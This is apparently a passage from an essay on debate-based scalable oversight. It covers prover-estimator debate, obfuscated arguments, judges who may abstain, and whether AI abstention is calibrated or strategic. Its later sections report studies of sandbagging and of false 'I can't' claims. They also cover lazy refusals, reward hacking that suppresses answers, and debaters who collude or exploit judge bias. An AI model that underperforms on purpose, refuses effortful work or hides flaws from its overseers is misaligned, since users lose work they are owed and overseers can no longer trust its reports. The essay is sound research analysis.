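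Barnes and Christiano also discouraged debaters from stalling by repeatedly returning to the same question. A debater had to give up a little of its score to open the next round, and the debate ended if neither was willing to do so. This rule doesn't help an honest debater who cannot find the flaw.

### Penalising both sides

If the game doesn't have to be zero-sum, the judge can make stalling unattractive to both debaters. Abram Demski suggested one way in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. A debater earns 1 point for apparently refuting the previous statement, earns 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing, and loses 2 if its own statement is refuted. The judge scores each statement as it comes, so a debater that has already lied does not improve its position by lying again.

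The loss from being refuted has to be larger than the gain from a convincing claim because the debate may stop before the opponent can reply. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, and an honest opponent will refute any lie if it continues. If a convincing lie gains 1 point and a refutation takes away 1 point, the lie earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, which is better than conceding. If a refutation takes away 2 points, the lie loses 0.8 points on average.

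Vojtěch Kovařík argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that debate depends on the game being zero-sum. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the debater's chance of winning was 50%, rising to 55% whenever the judge isn't confused. If confusion counts as a draw, pointing out the flaw earns 0.09 on average. If both debaters lose a point when the judge is confused, it earns −0.01, so the debater does better by keeping quiet. More generally, once two debaters can raise their combined reward, they have a reason to overlook each other's mistakes.

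Demski accepted that this was a problem for his scheme if every argument, sound or not, had some reply that would fool the judge. Repeated play would then resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each debater does better if both hold back. After a discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, he also conceded that he had given little reason to prefer non-zero-sum payoffs. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest debate from a dishonest one, whatever the scores.

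### Judges who may withhold a verdict

Most of these payoff rules are theoretical, but several projects have let judges remain undecided. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. The judges had up to five minutes with the text and saw excerpts from it. In some cases they also read an argument for each answer and then a counter-argument. At first, the payments made abstaining worthwhile for judges less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% because judges were more confident than expected.

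| Condition at the final judgement | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts only, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts only, 75% threshold | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Excerpts and arguments, 60% threshold | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Excerpts and arguments, 75% threshold | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When judges saw arguments, the higher threshold removed about as many correct answers as wrong ones. The extra abstentions were worthwhile on average, because judges should have withheld any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy. The study paid judges to abstain, but writers earned bonuses only when judges chose the answer they were arguing for, so writers earned nothing by making a judge unsure.

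*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a stricter standard, under which a judge may stay at 50–50 even if one debater argued much better, and should resolve the debate with high confidence only when the evidence for an answer is fully satisfactory. Bowman accepts that many debates may remain unresolved, as long as the resolved ones are right. In a study at New York University with human debaters, judges were about 84% accurate, but still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

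Bowman's debaters are rewarded according to the judge's confidence. If she ends at 75% in one debater's favour, that debater gains a little and its opponent loses a little. If she stays at 50–50, they in effect split the reward. The judge therefore doesn't have to guess, but a debater who is losing can still do better by leaving her undecided. Irving and colleagues point out that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind may take a wild risk. Graded rewards remove that temptation because they penalise risks that make the debater's average result worse.

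*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems in which one model writes a mathematics question and another answers it. The first model can then criticize the answer by pointing to a specific error. A checker with a fixed budget upholds the criticism, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The test accepts an answer if no valid criticism succeeds, which shows only that the answer survived scrutiny.

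The questioner can also make an obscurity critique, which claims that nobody can verify the answer within the budget because important steps are missing, unexplained or imprecise. The critique has to identify these gaps. If it succeeds, the answering model loses, even if its answer is true. The answering model therefore has to make its reasoning checkable, while the questioner has to prove any errors it alleges. A proof by computation that takes too long to check also counts as obscure. It is less clear whether an obfuscated argument counts if it states every step precisely but has too many steps.

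If the human adjudicators cannot resolve a criticism, the test drops the case from the rankings. This would benefit an answering model that expects to lose, though nothing in the experiment trained models to exploit it. An honest admission of failure counts as a loss, just as a wrong answer does. The test filters out many questions that exceed the checking budget at the start, because the questioner must supply an answer that survives criticism, including obscurity critiques, from every other model.

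Marro and colleagues used eight models, 352 questions and about 90 hours of human adjudication. The models' scores agreed fairly well with their results in three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). Another AI model classified 4.2% of the pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question as contradictory. At least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong, although nobody had proved it wrong.

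Two other experiments from 2026 always required a verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model, the judge, must label the solution correct or incorrect. Debate improved the labels for three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong solution teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This supports putting the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, although rejecting every hard-to-check answer would also discourage honest work on difficult questions.

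*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared standard debate with discussions in which two models could change their minds. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates. If the models still disagreed at the end, the judge had to choose an answer anyway. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models were generally trying to find the truth, so the result doesn't show how the method would work with a model that bluffs.

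### Writing out the whole argument

Requiring a complete argument before the debate begins is one way to prevent stalemates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that this can save the judge nearly all of the work. In the basic version, one debater writes out every step in a form that a person could judge, the other names one step as wrong, and the judge's ruling on that step decides the debate.

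Bob can check each step himself, so he should be able to identify any mistake rather than say only that there must be an error somewhere. A person who takes a minute to judge each step would need about 167 hours to check a 10,000-step argument, but the debate needs only one minute of her time. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater also needs little more computation than solving the problem would take. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

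Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and Bob can challenge a probability he thinks is wrong. The judge then collects several human judgements of the challenged step to check whether Alice's probability is close enough. The number of judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

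Doubly-efficient debate requires a full argument that people could judge and that the debaters can write and read in its entirety. It therefore saves the judge's time but is still subject to the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. The method would help the code reviewer if an AI could write a complete justification of the 4,000-line change, even one that would take her months to read, but not if the AI's confidence came from learned patterns it could not spell out.

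*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether debaters could avoid writing out every step in full. In the earlier example, an AI's 10,000 steps became 100 million when written out for people, or 10,000 for each original step. Alice could instead list the original steps, let Bob choose one, and explain only that one, for a total of 20,000 steps. But if neither debater knows which of the original steps is wrong, Bob may need all of them explained, which would bring the total back to about 100 million.

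The essay proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the result has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can catch a false claim. This works only if the test question looks just like the real one and Bob can make questions with known answers. He can't do that for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, because making a solved example is as hard as finding a solution.

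A commenter pointed out that the proposal has another gap because the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". Someone replied that repeated "I don't know" answers would count against Alice only if the test questions were about as hard as the original question, and that nobody knew how to make this condition precise. They also mentioned a different protocol with better properties, which was probably prover-estimator debate.

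## Prover-estimator debate: rejecting arguments that cannot be settled

An obfuscated argument works in ordinary debate because the opponent has to name the faulty step to win. Prover-estimator debate drops that requirement. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the protocol, which the two developed with Georgios Piliouras. In July 2026 the three corrected an error in their main theorem, and the bounds below include the correction.

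### A debate, round by round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They debate whether the 4,000-line change is safe, with two rounds of splitting allowed before a person judges.

1. Alice answers yes or no.
2. Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A program draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
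3. Alice splits the claim into q parts whose answers together decide it, such as "this file has no security flaw" for each of q files. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
5. The program compares Bob's new probabilities with his old one. Suppose he gave the claim 50%, and his figures for the parts imply 90%. Alice then gains in proportion to the gap of 0.4 if she said "too low", loses as much if she said "too high", and gets nothing for "about right". (The program uses random draws for this too, which give the same result on average.)
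6. Alice picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
7. After the last split, a person judges the part Alice picked. Alice gains if Bob's estimate is off in the direction she named, and loses if it is off in the other direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the amounts at stake grow each round. With a growth factor of 4, they are 1/64 in step 2, 1/16 after the first split, 1/4 after the second and 1 when the person judges. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for that final check, so Alice can't adjust the facts to suit the part she ended up defending.

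### One false part that nobody can find

Suppose the change has a flaw and Alice says it is safe. She splits it into 100 parts and claims that each is free of flaws. One of these claims is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which.

In ordinary debate Bob would have to attack one part, and 99 times out of 100 he would attack a sound one and lose. In prover-estimator debate he can give the main claim a probability of 0 and say that exactly one part is false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each part a 99% probability of being true. His figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison between them. If she picks a part and says that Bob's 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the part is sound, and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is flawed. Her average gain is (99 × 0.01 − 0.99)/100, which is zero. Saying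 "too high" also gives an average of zero.

If Alice hides the flaw again by splitting her chosen part into 100 more, Bob spreads his 1% doubt across them, so his estimate for a sound part is off by at most 0.01%. In general, if each split makes q parts, the error shrinks to 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

### Why the rewards grow

Bob can also be the dishonest one. Suppose the change is safe, Alice says so, and Bob puts the probability at 20% to deprive her of her initial reward. He could hide this lie by spreading it over the parts, as he spread his honest doubt over the 100 parts above, though how thinly he can spread it depends on the argument.

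An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about its parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. Precisely, if Bob's probability for each part is within ε of the truth (1 for a true part and 0 for a false one), the probability his probabilities imply for the claim must be within ρε of the truth, however his errors are arranged. At each split, Alice follows the part where Bob is most wrong. With ρ = 4, if he is off by 0.8 on the main claim, he must be off by at least 0.2 on the first part she follows and at least 0.05 on the next.

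His estimates are eventually checked against the truth, at the latest when the person judges. The table shows how much he loses, depending on when this happens.

| When Bob's estimates become accurate | Error he has carried until then | Amount at stake | Cost to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first split | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| After the second split | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| At the human check | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

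The lie shrinks by a factor of 4 at each split and the stakes grow by the same factor, so waiting doesn't help him. The lie saved him 0.8/64, or 0.0125, at the start, but he loses at least 0.05 because of it.

Alice can collect this only if she knows the correct answer to every part, since she has to name the direction of Bob's errors and follow the largest one. This knowledge is therefore a separate condition of the theorem.

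### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of rounds of splitting. The theorem has two halves.

Completeness says that honesty earns a minimum reward. Suppose that for at least a share 1 − γ of questions Alice can answer every part of her argument, and that for at least a share 1 − γ the argument is ρ-stable. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions an honest Alice earns, on average, at least

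1/ρ^(d+1),

no matter how much computation Bob has. In the example that is 1/4³, or 0.0156.

Soundness limits what dishonesty can earn. If Alice answers a share a of the questions correctly, some strategy for Bob holds her average reward to at most

a/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The trainer can make the margin η as small as they like, but a smaller margin requires more computation from Bob. In the example, an Alice who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.0141 + η. Honesty is the better policy only if η is smaller than the difference of about 0.0016. This half doesn't depend on stability or on Alice knowing anything.

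Completeness holds however Bob plays, but soundness depends on Bob responding well to Alice's current strategy. This makes the debate a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game, so training should update Bob several times for every update to Alice.

The forum post describes the earlier and more demanding version, in which errors had to shrink at each level from the parts up to the main claim. For example, if Bob gave each part a 90% probability, he should give the main claim a higher one, such as 95%. The corrected theorem lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level but guarantees a correspondingly lower reward.

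### Votes and chains

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a majority vote among q pieces of evidence decides the claim, and at least three-quarters of them support the correct conclusion. Bob can change the result only by making at least a quarter of the answers wrong. If each answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the average number of wrong answers is at most qε, so the probability that q/4 or more are wrong is at most 4ε. The argument is therefore ρ-stable with ρ = 4, regardless of q.

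In a chain, all q steps have to hold. The chance that at least one fails is at most qε, the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). Bob can reach that figure by arranging his errors so that no two occur together, which gives ρ = q. For example, if he gives each of 100 true steps a probability of 99%, he can imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

The next table applies both to an argument with 4,096 final parts, roughly one for each line of the code change.

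| Parts per split (q) | Rounds of splitting (d) | Guaranteed reward, votes (ρ = 4) | Guaranteed reward, chains (ρ = q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 1/1,024 | 1/32,768 |
| 16 | 3 | 1/256 | 1/65,536 |
| 64 | 2 | 1/64 | 1/262,144 |

For chains, the guarantee is smaller than 1/4,096, which is the chance of finding a single flawed line by reading one line at random. A trainer would need an enormous number of debates to detect a signal that small, and could do just as well with spot checks.

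The claim "This change has no security flaw" is naturally a chain, because one bad line makes it false. A construction that goes back to John von Neumann can make some chains more stable. For every judgement that a person would have to make, Alice supplies several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority decides. For example, a function might pass its tests, and a static analyser and a second model might both find no flaw in it.

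The pieces of evidence may not be independent. If the tests and the second model both rely on the same misreading of the specification, they will both be wrong, and human verdicts on the separate pieces won't reveal it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that an AI could make people overconfident by supplying many pieces of evidence that look independent but share a source. It also concedes that most practical arguments will contain at least one unstable step. For example, someone might have to spell out what the question means before gathering evidence, and a mistake there makes everything after it unreliable. The theorem treats such steps as known to everybody, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

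Nobody knows how many interesting questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the institute, suggested testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

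### What happens to an over-budget question

Suppose the 4,000 lines are safe, Alice knows it, and her only argument is a chain covering every line. The trainer has set the stakes for ρ = 4 with two splits into 64 parts. Bob gives "safe" a probability of 0, says that one of the 64 blocks has a flaw, and then says that one of the 64 lines in a block does. His probabilities are consistent at every level. When the reviewer checks the line Alice has picked, Bob is off by only 1/4,096, so Alice earns 0.00024. A stable argument would have earned her at least 0.0156.

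Answering "not safe" would not help her, because Bob could then put the probability of "safe" near 1 and she would get no reward. Since neither answer gets her much reward, the protocol in effect rejects true claims whose only supporting arguments are unstable, along with obfuscated arguments.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, count this as a safe outcome. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and relies on prover-estimator debate to train the agent to be honest. They write that the protocol "will simply return no answer" on questions without stable arguments. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, but not less safe, though they add that the protocol would not be very useful if instability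 affected a large share of the questions people care about.

That description claims more than the rules provide. Alice must answer yes or no in step 1 even on unstable questions, where no reward favours the right answer. UK AISI says in its later list that where no perfect answer exists, the theorems guarantee nothing and "the debate could output anything". The protocol yields "no answer" only if a developer notices that the rewards are low and discards Alice's answer.

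If Alice's reward, averaged over many questions, stays well below 1/ρ^(d+1) against a strong Bob, she is often wrong or her arguments are often unstable. Either way, the developer knows that the training has not worked. A high average is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that Bob is weak. The result of a single debate is partly chance, so a low reward on one code change doesn't show that the change is over-budget.

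The safety case comes closer to a refusal in how it treats the agent's finished work. The agent runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back a document like a research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true every time. A paper that fails is not used, whether it was false or just too hard to defend.

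The protocol removes the reward for bluffing but doesn't reward Alice for saying that a question is over-budget. Bob's probabilities are the closest it comes to an admission of doubt, but they describe how likely a claim is to be true, not whether the reviewer could check it.

A trainer could try adding a third reply, "this can't be settled here", although the theorem covers only yes and no. In the example, an Alice who guesses and is right half the time earns at most 0.0078 + η, and one who knows the answer and has a stable argument earns at least 0.0156. A reward of 0.01 for the third reply would fall between the two. It would also attract an Alice who knows the answer but whose only argument is a chain, which is the case an over-budget report is meant for. But an Alice who doesn't know the answer would earn the same 0.01, and in the certificate experiments, this kind of fixed, unchecked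 reward trained models to stop trying.

As an alternative, UK AISI suggests asking for honesty where correctness is out of reach. It tentatively defines an answer as honest if no small program that uses the AI's own abilities could do much better than chance at telling the correct lines of reasoning from the incorrect ones. Alice could then be wrong, but only in ways she could not have noticed. A theorem for this weaker property might require less stability, and debate would return the model's actual best guess when certainty is impossible.

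### Barnes's objections and Irving's replies

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Paul Christiano, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work, especially by a formal setting in which one could prove something meaningful. But she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the full paper's title a bit misleading because it suggests that the protocol avoids them.

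Her reason was that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. Barnes did not think the protocol did this for the examples in her original post. Pfau had suggested that many people who knew about the problem should still change their minds, because they had not realised that it was only about completeness. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

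Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim or because most things a debater knows have a compact, stable argument. She thought counterexamples to the second reason were easy to find, such as unsupervised translation, where a system learns to translate without example translations. She also acknowledged that the people in her experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

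She also hoped for a protocol that separates two kinds of long, fragile argument. In the first kind, the debaters understand the subject well enough to quickly see which branch contains a flaw, if there is one, while in the second they would have no idea which branch it was in. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater's proof is of the first kind, because a debater who understands the mathematics can soon tell whether a proposed lemma is right, and the dishonest debater's claims about factors are of the second. A judge who could tell the two kinds apart could trust many arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

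They also discussed how strict the stability condition is. Barnes pointed out that, in the version she was reading, it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected theorem allows such arguments but guarantees little about them, as the table of votes and chains shows. Barnes thought that compactness mattered as well as stability, and that the deciding factor was how fast the judge gains evidence about which debater is lying. Irving added that Alice must know the answers to her own parts. Otherwise, he said, one could re-encode almost any problem so that it had plenty of "independent evidence" that nobody could evaluate.

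Irving and Barnes largely agreed about experiments. Irving thought the studies since Barnes's had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and she wanted the standard to be getting the right answer very reliably. She argued that showing a statistically significant gain over a baseline takes many examples, which pushes researchers towards cheap, shallow ones.

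### What Bob has to know

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Under the rules, Alice could profit from hiding a flaw and then revealing it. If she plants a flaw in one of 100 parts and Bob gives each part a probability of 99%, she can pick the flawed part, say "too high", and gain 0.99 times the stake.

Irving replied that the protocol assumes Alice and Bob have the same abilities, for instance because they are copies of one model, and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or at least her context. The theorem includes this assumption by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy as often as he needs. Irving expects the guarantee to fail if Alice is much stronger than Bob or very different from him.

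Bob may need a lot of computation even if he has the same abilities as Alice. The proof constructs him with a procedure that starts from any probabilities and searches for a test Alice could carry out, such as picking a certain part and saying "too low", that gains her more than a small amount δ on average. If there is one, the procedure shifts the probabilities slightly in the direction that removes the gain, then repeats the search. After at most a constant times 2^q/δ² shifts, no such test remains, so Alice can't gain more than δ on average by telling Bob's probabilities from the truth. The 2^q is the number of ways in which q parts can be true or false.

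The resulting Bob is a program whose size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits and each consultation of Alice counts as one operation. For q = 8 the factor 2^(3q) is about 17 million, for q = 16 about 280 trillion, and for q = 64 about 6 × 10^57. So the wide splits that gave majority votes the best guaranteed reward are the ones that this bound makes hopeless. It is only an upper bound, and a trained network might do with far less.

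Nobody can carry out the construction, because every shift requires the correct answers to the questions. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, so training would have to find him. UK AISI suspects that this requires an exponential-time method in general, and asks for a proof, a counterexample, or natural assumptions under which a faster method would work.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists other limitations of prover-estimator debate: its guarantees hold only on average and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than those of earlier protocols. It proposes a replacement that is simpler to run and analyse, but the new protocol handles exactly the same class of sufficiently stable problems, so it doesn't help settle the reviewer's chain of 4,000 lines.

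The whole method also depends on the final human check. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but a consistent bias would not. A third commenter suggested that if people always find cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones, Alice can choose parts that exploit this. Bob then loses whether he disagrees with the judge or agrees and so contradicts himself. Irving called this a big issue, explaining that debate is a shortcut to the verdict people would reach by examining every branch, and it can't help if that verdict would be wrong.

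Training would need far more verdicts than people can give, so Buhl and colleagues plan to have a model imitate the human judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct their beliefs in experiments with 507 people. Weaker language models mostly showed no comparable gain, and in some settings debate made them less accurate. The experiments tested debate in general rather than this protocol, but they suggest that a developer should compare a simulated judge with human judges before relying on it.

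### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play both the prover, Alice, and the estimator, Bob, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice argued that a given option was correct, and Bob assigned probabilities to her subclaims. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Bob learned from the Brier score of his estimates in every iteration, and Alice learned through GRPO in every fifth iteration.

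Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend, and Alice's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though he had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that training doesn't automatically find the behaviour that incentives favour at equilibrium, and that small scale doesn't fully explain the failure. The first point is fair, but their evidence for the second is weak. Measurements from the 1-billion-parameter run show that Alice barely moved from her starting point, so she had hardly begun to respond to the incentives. The models were small, the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, and the debates were too shallow for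 the deep, branching arguments in which obfuscation arises. The experiment included no deliberately hidden flaws. During training, a stronger model also told Bob which subclaims were true, which is help he would not have on an over-budget question.

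## Telling calibrated abstention from strategic abstention

If a trainer gave Alice a fixed reward for replying "this can't be settled here", she could get it whether her argument was too long to check or she had never looked for one. The overseer would see the same reply in both cases.

A system that abstains in a calibrated way does so only when its probability of being right is below the threshold t. A system that abstains strategically does so because not answering is rewarded or convenient, so it also declines questions it could have answered. Suppose two models each decline 30 of 100 questions. If they have to answer those 30, the first model gets 9 right and the second gets 27. At λ = 1, abstaining therefore raises the first model's score by 12 points (21 − 9) and lowers the second's by 24 (27 − 3).

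Calibrated systems also respond to rewards, since a higher λ raises the threshold for answering, but they still answer the questions above that threshold. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the model trained at a penalty of 2.93 abstained rarely, and more often on harder problems. It declined 11% of the test problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the rest. The model trained at a penalty of 9.38 declined even problems that the original model had always solved.

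An over-budget report should depend on how long the overseer would need to check. Suppose the AI has found an input that crashes the new code, and the reviewer could test that input in a minute. If the AI tells her that she can't settle the question in an hour, the report is false, however well calibrated the AI is.

A system may abstain on questions it could answer because it learned the habit in training, because answering takes effort, or because it is deliberately underperforming. A developer could correct a habit with better training examples and change the rewards to encourage effort. Deliberate underperformance is more serious because it casts doubt on the system's other answers.

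### A habit of choosing "Unknown"

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions. For each question, the model had to judge from a list of premises whether a conclusion was true or false. Half the questions came from FLD, a computer-generated set, and half from FOLIO, a human-written one. The researchers then asked the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option, which was never the right answer.

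| Model | FLD accuracy, without and with the option | Chose "Unknown" on FLD | FOLIO accuracy, without and with the option | Chose "Unknown" on FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4%, 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0%, 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9%, 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2%, 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5%, 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0%, 79.2% | 15.4% |

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth value and would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". The choice was also stable. When the researchers repeated the questions three times, the models chose "Unknown" every time on 66% of the questions they had originally declined. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects made little difference.

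Ling and colleagues trace the habit mainly to instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Training examples that rightly decline an unanswerable question look the same as examples that decline a hard one, so the model may learn to treat both kinds of question alike. In Google's Gemma 4 family, larger instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" less often.

When the researchers removed the option to abstain again, the models got about 66% of the declined questions right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions and abstained because of bias. But guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right, so if the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third. Answering would have been worthwhile on average at λ = 1 but not at λ = 3, so many of the abstentions would be reasonable for someone who minds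 errors.

In these datasets, "Unknown" is also the correct label for a conclusion that the premises neither prove nor disprove, so a model that chooses it may be making a mistaken claim about the premises instead of admitting ignorance. This would explain why the models answered that the question was unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time when Ling and colleagues asked whether they had abstained for that reason or because of their own inability.

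### Avoided effort and missing answers

The search agents in AWA-RL gave a one-line refusal instead of doing a long search. This "lazy refusal" is a fairly clear case of avoided effort. In other experiments, it is hard to tell whether a model avoided effort or ran out of tokens.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) describe what they call strategic abstention in a model that answers legal questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length, not correctness. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning problems, and asked it to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

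| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, since 65.7% of 10.9% is 7.2%. The higher accuracy among the remaining answers means little, because there were only about 35. On a smaller test set, the trained model answered five questions and got one right.

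The experiment also limited responses to 256 tokens. The model's responses averaged 136 tokens early in training, 250 in the second half, and exactly 256 in the last batch. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than fit within the limit. Because the answer had to come last, the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk say that they can't yet distinguish a learned preference for not answering from answers cut off by the limit, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

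This caveat weakens the case for the word "strategic" in their subtitle, "Reward Hacking as Strategic Abstention in Legal Reasoning Models". Their program recorded an abstention whenever it couldn't find an answer line, so an essay that stopped mid-sentence counted the same as "I don't know". They also prove that never answering is an optimal response to such a reward. But the proof assumes that a response can be just as long and have just as many citations with an answer as without one, so answering can earn just as much. The reward favours leaving the answer out only when answers make responses shorter, or when the answer line takes up space that could hold words that earn more. The model was also barely better than chance before training, so there is little sign that it withheld answers it knew. The experiment does show that rewarding a model for looking thorough can make it stop giving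 answers.

### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". They worry about it because developers choose safeguards partly based on how capable a model appears.

There is good evidence that models can underperform on purpose. *Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that changing only the stated consequences of a good score lowered the model's accuracy from 96–97% to 18–24%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

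The evidence that models choose to do this unprompted is weaker. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an early study whose instructions told the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. A low score there shows that the model followed instructions. In another study, researchers gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. A researcher interviewed by Robert Wiblin described models that, without an assigned goal, decided to get six of ten fairly simple maths questions wrong and then did so.

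None of these studies shows a model underperforming on purpose by saying "I don't know" or "this is too hard to check". The usual measures would miss it. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a second model, after reading the transcript, judges that the error was deliberate. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) discusses a test from forensic psychology, where examiners use it to detect people who feign memory loss or other impairments. Someone who knows nothing should get about 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, so a score of 20 suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. Someone who says "I don't know" 80 times gives no such sign. (Even with wrong answers the test can fail, because the small models in that paper responded to instructions to underperform by favouring certain answer positions.)

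Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes the closest case, in some older Claude models. Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat or a mango out of text characters, but when asked whether it could draw a bomb or death, it said it didn't have that ability. This switch occurred in about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects tested, and the reverse never occurred. The post makes no strong claim about how common the behaviour is or what causes it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't show it for these drawings. A false "I can't" resembles a false "I don't know", but these models denied an ability when the subject was unwelcome, rather than declining a factual question to lower a score.

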